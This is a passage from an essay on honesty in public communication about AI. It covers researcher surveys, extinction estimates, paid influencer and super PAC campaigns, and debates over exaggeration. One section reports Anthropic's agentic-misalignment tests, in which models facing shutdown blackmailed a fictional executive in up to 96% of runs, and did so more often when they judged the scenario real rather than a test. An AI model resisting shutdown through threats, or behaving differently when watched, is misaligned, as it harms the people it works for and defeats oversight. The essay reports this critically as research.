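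The summary leaves out the 15% response rate. It would belong there if worried researchers had been much more likely to reply, but AI Impacts has decent evidence against this. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to how the extinction question was framed. The answers from respondents who had hardly thought about the issue don't address that objection and could even strengthen it, since people who are new to a question are probably the most easily influenced by its wording.

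Researchers who want to reassure people can over-read a survey too. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. The team described the results in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with the answer "Our survey suggests not" in the headline. The evidence was an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" That is a good way to learn what comes to mind first, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry most about deepfakes, which she sees every day. The 2023 survey that produced the 5% median also found that 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts, which is not a neutral judge because it runs a rival survey, adds that only 4% of the people O'Donovan's team contacted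 replied.

Survey results can also look like a trend when the questions were different. In 2023, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents to O'Donovan's survey said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A campaigner could plot 35%, 40% and over 50% on a chart and announce that researchers are turning against AI. That may be true, but the first two figures don't measure the same thing, because a person can reject "as quickly as possible" and still be happy with the current speed.

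### What people hear in "10%"

In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and many who saw it were shocked to learn that AI researchers routinely discuss such numbers. Axios explains that researchers inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but to people outside it sounds like a safety official announcing the odds of a crash.

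Each group could learn from the other. A 10% estimate based on a thousand flights differs from one based on a single person's judgement, because the second could change a great deal after one good argument. The public should know which kind they are hearing. But people shouldn't dismiss an estimate just because it is shorthand for uncertainty. If Hubinger has thought carefully and still can't get his estimate below 10%, he should act as if there is a 10% chance, and so should anyone who trusts him. He can make both points by saying, "Nobody can calculate this, but my own guess is more than one in ten."

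### Blackmail in up to 96% of runs

A speaker describing a laboratory experiment can at least report how often something happened. In 2025, Anthropic published tests of what it called "agentic misalignment", meaning that an AI system working on its own deliberately harms the organisation that uses it. In the best-known scenario, a model managed email for an invented company and read messages showing that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody had told the model to blackmail him, but Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, and three models from other companies did so in about 80% of runs.

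The report also explained why these numbers don't measure how often AI blackmails people. Anthropic had deliberately closed off the gentler options, leaving the model little choice but to blackmail the executive or accept being replaced. It had also placed the affair and the shutdown conspicuously close together, which might have suggested using one against the other. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. In a variation where Claude Opus 4 considered whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive about 55% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and about 7% of the time when it concluded that it was in a test.

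For comparison, if a car model's airbags fail in 96% of crash tests, the manufacturer has a serious problem, but that doesn't mean drivers have a 96% chance of an accident.

The conditions disappeared as people retold the result. Shortform's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, a summary of a podcast conversation between Tristan Harris and Sam Harris, reports that "79-96% of major AI models" developed extortion strategies when they faced shutdown. It mentions that these were simulations, but it turns a percentage of runs into a percentage of models. The introduction to an interview with Tristan Harris on The Singju Post (2025) omits the simulations entirely and refers to AI systems that can already "blackmail humans". Tristan Harris may have explained the test properly in both conversations, since other people wrote the summary and the introduction, but someone who reads only those texts won't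 find out.

Sceptics can mislead people in the other direction by saying "it was only a made-up story". The model chose blackmail without being told to, and did so more often when it took the story to be real. A careful campaigner could say that leading AI models of 2025 usually blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down, in a test designed to leave them few alternatives. That is still alarming, and listeners can tell what they should be alarmed about.

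### Predictions that sound like promises

Optimistic forecasts deserve the same treatment. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil put the Singularity in 2045 and expected it to transform the whole human life cycle, including death. Horner notes in *Googling the Future* that Kurzweil wrote "There will be no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine" without even a cautious "may".

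Kurzweil based his confidence on what he called the law of accelerating returns, under which information technology grows exponentially through six epochs of history. Horner objects that Kurzweil ignores the limits that growth eventually meets, even in science, and mistakes a trend that may be local and temporary for a principle of the universe. Horner's ethical complaint is that a speaker who says "will" devalues people's ability to shape technology together, because a future that obeys a law leaves them nothing to decide. He concludes that technological forecasting as a whole is "essentially fraudulent", and that it either deludes people for a while or, worse, wastes resources.

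The point about choice is good and applies to cures. Whether AI cures a disease depends on who pays for the research, who runs the trials and which rules they follow. Voters have a say in these things, and saying that AI "will" cure a disease treats them as settled. But the charge of fraud goes too far, because fraud requires an intention to deceive and Kurzweil seems to have believed what he wrote. Horner's argument would also condemn every warning about AI, along with any government that prepared for either outcome. AI Impacts replies to this sort of scepticism that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, whether or not anybody admits it. AI has since advanced so fast that a government that ignored all forecasts would have been badly unprepared.

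Some critics of bold forecasts are as confident as the people they criticise. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) complains, with some justification, that the AI industry has a "thriving culture of overstating and overpromising". He then writes that there is "no reason to believe" that software designed to pursue a fixed goal could make domination its purpose. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell has given a well-known reason, which is that a capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources because this helps it complete almost any task. AI Impacts put an argument containing this idea to researchers in Russell's words, and in 2023, 54% thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Grba could reject the argument without claiming that there is no reason.

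A company head's forecast also differs from Kurzweil's, because he runs the company that is supposed to make it come true. When he says that AI will cure most diseases within a decade, people may support him because they take this as a commitment. If the cures don't arrive, he can say it was only a prediction. He could make the statement more honest by also predicting something people can check sooner, such as how many drugs designed with AI will have passed their final trials in four years, and by saying what he will conclude if the number is lower.

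### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many campaigners and executives would accept all this and still leave out the uncertainty, because they think doubts make them sound weak. Communication guides offer some support for this view. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* lists aversion to uncertainty as an obstacle for speakers, and says people tend to demand exact information even when nobody has it.

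The best-known test of the fear that admitting uncertainty reduces public trust is *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures for quantities such as unemployment, with or without an indication of uncertainty. Those shown the uncertainty noticed it, but they trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Most of the drop came when the text said in words that the figure was uncertain, while a numerical range reduced trust much less.

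These were estimates of things that already existed, and nobody can calculate a range for human extinction the way a statistician can for unemployment. Experts also disagree with one another about AI. A 2020 review by Gustafson and Rice found that news of such disagreement often put people off, whereas error ranges and probabilities rarely did.

John Kerr and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent Communication of Evidence Does Not Undermine Public Trust in Evidence*, tested something closer to the choice a campaigner faces. They gave people in Britain either a persuasive text or a balanced one that included risks, benefits and uncertainties. People trusted the two texts on Covid vaccines about equally, but they trusted the balanced text on nuclear power more than the persuasive one. In both experiments, readers who had started out neutral or opposed trusted the balanced text more. But the persuasive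 text won more support for nuclear power, even though readers trusted it less.

Honesty about uncertainty probably doesn't reduce trust in a speaker much, and it may increase trust among the people who are hardest to persuade. But it can reduce agreement, at least at first. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had this conflict in mind when he spoke of balancing being effective with being honest. A campaign has a real reason to prefer the persuasive text if it needs signatures by Friday, but it has a reason to prefer the one that states the uncertainty if it will need the same people to believe it next year. Kerr and colleagues didn't follow anyone for that long, though.

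### Shortening a caveat

The Ten Suggestions told writers to save endless caveats for their web pages. That is fair for endless caveats, but most messages have one or two that would change what a listener thinks, and these are usually short enough to include. It helps to build them into the sentence, because an editor will cut them if they come afterwards. Given van der Bles and colleagues' results, a number is also better than a general remark about uncertainty, and it often takes fewer words.

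The invented warning about systems that companies "cannot control" already has half of its correction, "may not be able to control". It still needs to tell the listener roughly how large the risk is. The campaigner could write:

> AI companies are building systems they may not be able to control, and most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least a 5% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction.

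This is about twice as long as the original. If she has room for only a few extra words, on a placard for example, she could drop the survey and keep the doubt:

> AI companies are building systems they may not be able to control. Some experts, though not all, see a serious risk that these systems will kill everyone.

Adding the three words "though not all" stops the listener from assuming that the experts agree. "A serious risk" is vaguer than 5%, but unlike "could", it rules out a one-in-two-thousand chance.

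The invented promise said that AI will cure most diseases within a decade if regulators stay out of the way. Supposing the executive does expect the cures, he could say:

> I expect AI to help cure most diseases, maybe within a decade, and sooner if regulators approve drug trials faster.

This is only five words longer. "I expect" marks the sentence as his own forecast, and "maybe" applies to the date, which is the least certain part. "Help" allows for the laboratories and hospitals that would do much of the work. The biggest change is at the end, where he now has to name the rule he wants to relax. A listener can then ask what that rule is for and whether faster approval would let more dangerous drugs through. If he can't name a rule, he should leave regulators out of the sentence.

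## Who speaks and who pays

An executive who says "I expect AI to help cure most diseases" makes clear that the forecast is his own, but this only helps listeners who know who he is. Listeners would have more reason to believe the same forecast from a cancer doctor with no stake in any AI company.

### How a source works as evidence

People can check very little of what they hear about AI, so they rely partly on who says it. A speaker's claim is evidence to the extent that he would be more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. If he would make it either way, the listener learns nothing from hearing him say it.

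Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a proposed AI law would cost her town jobs. A local teacher she follows online says that it would. If the teacher makes such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false, the teacher is four times as likely to make this claim if it is true. The woman's estimate should then rise from 20% to 50% under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. If two more equally reliable teachers independently said the same thing, her estimate should rise to 94%.

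Suppose that a company opposed to the law is paying all three teachers, and would have found three to say this whether or not it was true. The woman has learned nothing about jobs, so her estimate should still be 20%. If nobody tells her about the money, she will be far too confident, even if the teachers believe what they say and the company never asked them to lie.

A paid endorsement is usually still some evidence of what the speaker believes, because some people turn down work they disagree with. The source also matters less when the speaker gives reasons that listeners can check. But a payer who secretly funds a speaker the audience trusts wants people to think she reached her view independently. If she didn't, he is deceiving them about her, even if everything she says about AI is true. Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as hidden influence, would probably call this manipulative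 too.

### Borrowed prestige

A speaker can also gain credibility from people who haven't said they agree with him. In 2009, Hanson was due to speak at a Singularity Summit in New York that cost $500 to attend. The organisers called it the world's leading dialogue on the Singularity and promised sceptics as well as enthusiasts. In *Singularity PR Dupes?*, Hanson listed eight controversial claims associated with the word "Singularity", including that one very intelligent machine, or a cabal of them, will probably take over everything. He found only three speakers who would address the main disputes directly, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon, and all three were in favour. He expected to be the only speaker on the other side, and only on some claims and in passing, while the other distinguished guests talked about their usual subjects.

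Hanson suspected that the organisers hoped their claims about a machine soon taking over the world would seem more credible because credible people were speaking at the same event. A famous scientist might accept an invitation to talk about her own research whether or not those claims were true, so her presence is no evidence for them. Someone who only glances at the programme could easily take it as evidence. Hanson asked how common this strategy was, how well it worked, whether it was fair and how many of the guests agreed with the claims. He didn't answer these questions, and he was also lending the Summit his own name.

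One commenter was surprised that Hanson wasn't applauding the organisers for "their deft use of signaling". The commenter conceded that "leading dialog" might be slightly dishonest, but argued that the Summit would help Hanson's career by bringing futurism status, money and attention. That may be a reason for him to be grateful, but it doesn't make the event less misleading for the people who paid to attend. Another commenter thought everyone should stop using the word "Singularity". This is relevant because when one word covers eight claims, the audience can't tell which of them a speaker is endorsing.

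Citing experts, as PauseAI advises its volunteers to do, doesn't have this fault if the experts have made the claim. The Summit could have avoided it by stating in the programme that most speakers took no position on the Singularity.

### Election advertisements that don't mention AI

In the 2026 American midterm elections, super PACs used AI money to reach voters. These political groups can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they stay independent of the candidates. Koltai's analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), came out the day before the vote and covered more than 300 online video ad campaigns.

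The super PAC Leading the Future opposes rules it thinks would constrain AI. It funded one ad telling voters in Utah that they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, and another praising Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". The PAC has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders.

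The opposing network, Public First Action, wants AI safety rules and has received $40 million from Anthropic. It did much the same thing, funding one super PAC that supported a Texas Republican and another that supported a Texas Democrat, with messages about Trump to suit each set of voters. None of these four ads mentions AI, and Koltai found that ads from the two networks often don't. The Texas Tribune (2026) had reported in April that most ads by AI super PACs didn't explicitly mention AI. One ad came fairly close, promising that a candidate would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable.

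Leading the Future paid for messages that praised Gober as a MAGA warrior and, at the same time, for messages that praised McAdams for fighting back against MAGA. Both descriptions may well be true, but voters might reasonably assume that a group which calls Gober a MAGA warrior cares about MAGA and has checked that he is one. Because the group paid for both kinds of praise, its praise isn't evidence of what either man believes. Voters would learn more if they were told why people who invest in AI wanted both men in Congress.

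A determined voter could find out who was paying, because Leading the Future files its accounts with the Federal Election Commission. The filings show that it has passed on $20 million to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and another $20 million to American Mission, which addresses Republicans. Few people would guess from either name that the money had anything to do with AI.

Public First Action's funding is harder to trace because it is a "social welfare" organisation, which American law doesn't require to name its donors. The super PACs it funds do have to report what it gives them. Anthropic announced its donation, but another donor could choose not to. So the side campaigning for more openness from AI companies is using an organisation that has to disclose less about its donors than a super PAC does.

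It can also be hard to trace who receives the money. Birnbaum (2026) reports in Bloomberg that the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, has filed a complaint with the Commission accusing Think Big and American Mission of hiding who ultimately received over 90% of their spending. The complaint alleges that they passed the money through new Delaware companies with no public presence.

### Paid enthusiasm

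Build American AI is a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future. In May 2026, WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI* reported that the group was paying people with large online followings. Melissa Strahle, who posts about her life to 1.4 million followers, stood in front of an American flag and told them that the country needed to invest in American-made AI. She labelled the post an advertisement but didn't say whose it was.

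The campaign then turned to China. Marketing agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. WIRED found out because one agency invited its reporter to take part. A sample message began, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". A creator who had just learned this from the people paying her could truthfully say it, but her followers would think she had come across it herself and found it worrying enough to share.

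Labelling the video as an ad would only partly correct that impression. Followers wouldn't know that a political group with a position on AI law had paid for it, and might think a software company had. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposes Leading the Future, complains in its statement *ICYMI* (2026) that the campaign sought out influencers with left-of-centre audiences. If so, naming the payer mattered even more, because those audiences would probably be especially suspicious of that payer.

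A spokesman for Leading the Future told WIRED that the group was taking its message to the broadest possible audience and answering misinformation from "dark money doomer groups". It is entitled to answer its opponents, but it could do that under its own name. Josh Murphy, an ecologist with more than 130,000 followers, didn't reply to the offer he received. He said that generic praise for AI combined with aggressive messages about China felt off to him.

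Build American AI has also promoted a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads to collect sign-ups, or roughly a dollar a name. Many campaigns advertise their petitions, and the people who signed may have meant it. But "grassroots" suggests that they organised themselves, and politicians have reason to take self-organised supporters more seriously than people who clicked on an ad.

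Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, reports that Build American AI paid a contractor that used AI "journalists", who apparently didn't exist, to attack critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that it hadn't known about the platform and that an outside vendor seemed to have used it.

Other payments were harder to detect. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI on X. Their links to the articles first passed through a tracking address, which the investigation connected to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. It counted at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most posts gave no hint of payment, though one was labelled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI. Only three of the promoted articles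 urged caution about AI.

Model Republic is a project of the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, so it isn't neutral either. But it published its data, and it writes "likely" where it can't prove that a particular post was paid for. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Some of the promoted articles were probably paid for as well. One news site filed four of its five as sponsored. A reader who distrusted an influencer and checked the article would then have been consulting another paid source.

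Undisclosed paid endorsements seem easy to buy. In a sting described in NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), 35% of the TikTok influencers tested agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment. The sting was about elections generally, not AI.

### Paid warnings

Groups that warn about AI also buy advertising and pay creators. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched a campaign called Protect What's Human. Hardin (2026) wrote in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that it "could spend up to $8 million", starting in five states. Combs (2026) called it an $8 million blitz in *'Protect what's human'*, presenting the upper limit as a fixed amount. Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, reported spending of $1.2 million in that state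 on television, streaming and online ads.

FLI announced the campaign under its own name and said it wanted AI regulation. In one ad, it talks about the hands that built America and says a machine can't "teach a son right from wrong". A viewer who looks up FLI will find that it has also promoted a call to prohibit superintelligence, which she wouldn't guess from the line about hands. Still, she can learn who is trying to persuade her and what law they want without tracing money through several committees.

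In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), FLI says it has funded 30 projects by people making material about AI safety, and its application form gives a budget of $100,000 a month. To explain the appeal of working with creators, ControlAI said that all the videos on its own channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored of SciShow, the science programme of the YouTube star Hank Green, got 1.8 million. The payments bought access to audiences that already trusted the creators.

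That trust isn't necessarily misplaced. Green told the newspaper that he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of opinions, and that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Sponsored presenters rarely admit to disagreeing with their sponsors. Viewers who know about his doubts can separate his opinion from ControlAI's, though hearing about them in the sponsored episode itself would help most. The same article describes an eight-week fellowship for creators, who had to devote 60% of the content they made during it to AI's impact on society. The rule set only the subject, so a fellow could argue that the danger was exaggerated, though she might worry about displeasing her hosts.

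In September 2026, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder told her viewers that someone had offered to pay her to warn them about AI. *Everybody Who Isn’t ”Viewers Like You”* (4gravitons, 2026), a physics blogger's reply, connects the offer to effective altruists, a philanthropic movement some of whose members give grants for videos about AI risk. The blogger thinks approaching Hossenfelder was a bad idea, because her followers want her own judgement of other people's ideas, but that approaching a different YouTuber would have been perfectly reasonable. Government departments and companies have long paid for children's educational television, and few people think the funding corrupted the lessons.

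The distinction between teachers and independent judges is useful, but it doesn't excuse as much as the blogger suggests. Sponsors can safely pay someone to teach the alphabet because nobody disputes it. They could also safely pay someone to teach how AI models learn. But experts disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, so a presenter who teaches that it will has made a judgement, and viewers need to know who paid for it. The children's programmes also named their funders on air.

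Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, says the group that made Hossenfelder the offer wouldn't name its funder and had already written her script, including which papers to cite and how frightened to look. 4gravitons doesn't mention these terms. If Huxiu retold her account accurately, the offer resembled Build American AI's sample messages more than an educational grant. Either way, viewers heard about the offer from a creator who had turned it down, though one who accepted would have had a reason to keep quiet.

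### Warnings as sales pitches

AI companies' own staff say that their products are dangerous, so the companies don't have to pay anyone else to say it. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published in Fortune, Serazio (2026) argues that these warnings help sell the products. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." OpenAI and Anthropic also both hope to offer shares to the public, and companies need to be selling an extremely powerful technology to justify extremely high valuations.

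Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real and doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but he says that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". The technology critic Marx (2026) is harsher in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Marx thinks that talk of disaster impresses investors and wins press coverage, and that the companies themselves are the greater threat, particularly to the environment.

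Someone who warns of extinction claims both that the technology will be very powerful and that its makers may be unable to control it. The first claim may well attract investors, but it is less obvious that the second does. A company might sell more of a product by advertising its strength, but probably not by adding that making it could cause a deadly accident.

Serazio has studied more than seventy AI commercials, and the themes he mentions are empowerment and efficiency. So companies seem mostly to leave extinction out of their advertising, although Anthropic's commercial about "hard questions" is an exception. Leading the Future, funded partly by OpenAI's president, complains about "doomers", which suggests that it doesn't see their warnings as useful publicity.

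Serazio's argument fits Anthropic better than the industry as a whole. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the industry's super PACs accuse AI safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Two of the safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in the company. The public should know when someone who funds warnings about AI also has a stake in the company with a reputation for heeding them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he worries that many are "too cozy" with the companies, and so too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

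### Warnings that cost something

One reply to Serazio is that some people give something up to make their warnings. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." The denial proves little, since a marketer would say the same. His resignation is better evidence, because a researcher who only wanted to raise his company's value would have done better to stay. But Coxon also gained a huge audience, and a sincere person who gives up his job can still be wrong about AI. Evan Hubinger was still leading an Anthropic team when, according to Axios, he told the public that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His statement might have annoyed or pleased his employer, so it is harder to know what he gave up by making it.

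Companies can make sacrifices too. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. If Anthropic had only wanted its products to sound dangerous, it could have kept issuing warnings without delaying training.

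Days later, in response to Amodei's announcement, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. How much Anthropic gives up by delaying is better evidence of its sincerity than how much the delay helps the world. A company can make a real sacrifice that achieves almost nothing because its competitors carry on, so a small benefit doesn't mean the delay was for show.

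It is hard to judge from outside how much Anthropic is giving up. It is continuing its research on a smaller scale, so it may lose less than six weeks of progress. It may also benefit, since some customers and governments prefer a cautious company. The decision fits a company that believes its own warnings, but it also fits one that thinks a reputation for caution is worth a six-week delay. A year-long pause would be harder to explain as publicity.

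### Why a motive doesn't settle the question

If the critics are right that the companies would warn of extinction whether or not there was any danger, the warnings are worthless as evidence. A listener should then think the danger as likely as she did before she heard them, but no less likely. A man who sells flood barriers will say the river is going to rise whatever the weather, but his saying so doesn't make a flood less likely, and she can still check the gauge upstream.

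For AI, that means looking at evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the companies, such as arguments anyone can examine, tests by outsiders, and surveys of researchers, many of whom don't work for AI companies. Some of this evidence supports the warnings and some doesn't. A critic who has shown that Anthropic profits from fear still has to address all of this evidence.

The same applies when a company reports something that suits it. OpenAI (2026) said in *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* that it had banned a group of accounts, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American data centres while posing as Americans. OpenAI needs data centres, and its president helps to fund Leading the Future, which is reportedly paying for Build American AI's pro-data-centre ads. OpenAI therefore has a motive to publicise such accounts, but its description of them may still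 be accurate. If it is, opponents of data centres have also had help from a hidden source.

Much of the opposition also appears to be genuine. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an August survey in which 61% of American adults opposed new data centres near their homes. A spokesperson for Build American AI blamed "the loudest and most extreme voices", but that description doesn't fit a majority of adults. The group hasn't said exactly how much it is spending on the ads.

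### What disclosure would have to include

People can learn from the word "ad" only that somebody paid for the message. To judge it, they need to know who ultimately put up the money and what that person or group wants. If a speaker appears to be giving her own opinion, they also need to know whether the payer supplied the words and is paying others to say the same thing. This information belongs in the message itself, because an official filing protects only the few people who look it up.

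Disclosing who paid doesn't take long. A creator could say, "Build American AI paid me for this and suggested the wording. AI investors fund it, and it's paying other people too." A science presenter could say, "A group that wants to stop superintelligence paid for this episode. I wrote it, and I'm less worried than they are." The Inquirer article discusses OpenAI and mentions in brackets that The Washington Post has a content partnership with the company.

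Some practices would work nearly as well after a disclosure like this, while others depend on the audience not knowing.

| Practice | What full disclosure would add | Would it survive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinguished speakers at the Singularity Summit | Which of them accept the controversial claims | Yes, though their names would lend those claims less support |
| FLI's television ads | That FLI also worries about superintelligence | Yes, for viewers who want AI regulated anyway |
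| Sponsored science videos | Who chose the content, and whether the presenter agrees | Yes, if the presenter kept control |
| Creators reading out supplied opinions | That the opinions came from the payer | Hardly: "I just learned" would sound absurd |
| Unmarked posts promoting sponsored articles | That someone paid for the post and the article | No, because readers would see two adverts where they had seen two sources |
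| Warnings from AI companies | What the speaker and the company stand to gain | Yes, as far as the reasons given are good |

Some listeners will reject a good argument once they know who paid for it. A payer who hires a popular creator can't justify staying hidden by saying he wants people to judge the argument alone, because he hired her for her popularity. If he wants the argument judged alone, he can publish it without her.

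The super PAC ads are the hardest to fit into the table. An open version might say, "We invest in AI, and we're backing this candidate because we think he'll oppose strict rules for it." That would give voters a relevant reason to vote for or against him. Most American voters are sceptical of AI, as The Texas Tribune notes, so Leading the Future has an obvious reason to prefer other subjects. Public First Action has less to fear, because most Americans support government rules for AI, yet the ads it funded in Texas didn't mention AI either, perhaps because its strategists knew that few voters count it among their most important issues.

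## Whether high stakes justify spin

The strategists behind those advertisements could defend them without claiming to have been candid, by saying that AI may kill everyone or save millions of lives, and that getting the right people into Congress matters far more than whether voters in Utah know why somebody praised a candidate. People who would never mislead a friend for their own benefit can find this argument hard to resist.

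### The case for a little distortion

Suppose that a slightly exaggerated warning lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About eight billion people are alive, so the warning saves 8,000 lives on average, without counting anyone not yet born. Promoters of AI can make a similar calculation. If AI is going to end a disease that kills a million people a year, an advertisement that brings the cure forward by a week saves about 19,000 lives. Both examples are invented, but the argument would hold with much smaller numbers. The harm is that some people get a slightly wrong impression of AI, which most of them will soon forget.

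The case for spin is strongest when the distortion is mild, the speaker sincerely believes her conclusion, and her opponents are already spinning. She can also argue that her listeners are among the people she hopes to save, and that they would thank her if they knew.

She can also say that cautious speakers do harm. The climate scientist James Hansen and others have argued that their colleagues are often reluctant to speak out about extreme outcomes, and Hansen thinks this makes an effective response less likely. *A different kind of rigor* examines this complaint using the possible collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. But scientists who keep quiet about a danger they believe in are omitting something, so the complaint supports blunt speech better than it supports exaggeration.

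### Schneider's double ethical bind

Stephen Schneider described the temptation to spin in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that scientists in effect promise to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat, but that they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. To do that, they need public support and therefore a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, and make dramatic statements that barely mention doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant "being both."

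Schneider's critics usually left out the end of the quotation. In March 1996, the economist Julian Simon went further and misquoted Schneider in the newsletter of the American Physical Society as saying that scientists "should consider stretching the truth". Simon told the editor about the mistake once the issue was in print, but Schneider complained in his published reply that even the corrected quotation was misleading, because it still left out the last sentence and the phrase "double ethical bind".

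Schneider wrote that he had been criticising soundbites, not recommending exaggeration, and that he had campaigned against the idea that the ends justify the means. The missing sentence changes the meaning of the passage but doesn't remove the difficulty. Someone who hopes to be honest and effective still has to decide what to do when he can't be both, and the word "balance" suggests that he might give up some honesty.

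His two practical suggestions are more helpful. The first was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. A speaker on AI might say that we are driving fast through fog on an unmapped road. This takes five seconds and doesn't claim that anyone knows a disaster is ahead. The second was to write at every length, from editorials to books, so that people who want the caveats can find them. Yudkowsky's tiers of documents work the same way, and both approaches do little for people who read only the editorial.

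Schneider also urged scientists to explain which of their probabilities are subjective, and to warn audiences that scientists can estimate the odds but that deciding what to do is a value judgment. A speaker who follows this advice can describe a danger as dramatically as she likes without making her preferred policy sound like a scientific finding.

### Leading people well

The philosopher Stephen John doesn't share Schneider's hope of always being both honest and effective. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. In *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023), Figdor sets out John's reasoning before criticising it.

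John begins with two assumptions people make when they learn from experts whose work they can't check: that scientific institutions assert only what meets scientific standards, and that what meets those standards is worth believing. Neither assumption concerns what a particular scientist privately thinks, so a spokeswoman can properly announce her panel's conclusion even if she disagrees with it. A scientist who believes something on the basis of evidence that nobody has reviewed, however, should not assert it.

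Openness can also backfire, because many people have a false picture of how science works. In 2009, somebody published emails between climate scientists, one of whom had written of using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". In *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, a reply to John, Moore (2018) explains that the emails contained nothing like fraud, but outsiders judged them by a misleading image of good science.

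John accepts that honesty should be the default. His boldest claim is that if a hedged estimate would paralyse policy, an institution may give a falsely precise one that brings people to a true belief. He calls this "well-leading" people, as opposed to misleading them. But he says scientists shouldn't engage in "wishful speaking", which, by analogy with wishful thinking, presumably means asserting something because one would like people to believe it.

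He is right about the spokeswoman. A researcher who privately expects AI to kill everyone could present the milder findings of the *International AI Safety Report* on behalf of its authors, and nobody could reasonably object as long as she made clear whose findings they were.

Well-leading is much harder to apply to AI than to climate science, which is John's example. It makes sense only if the speaker's institution already knows which belief is true. Climate experts broadly agree, but AI experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from almost zero to almost one. A campaigner who leaves out the doubts is leading the public to her own opinion, and so is an executive who promises cures within a decade. On the reading above, John's limit would rule out both.

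Figdor also points out that people choose which of many competing institutions to believe, whereas John assumes they put scientific institutions first. Moore adds that well-leading works only on people who already trust the speaker, and is likely to further damage the experts' credibility among people who are suspicious. The public debate about AI includes many such people.

### Respect for the listener

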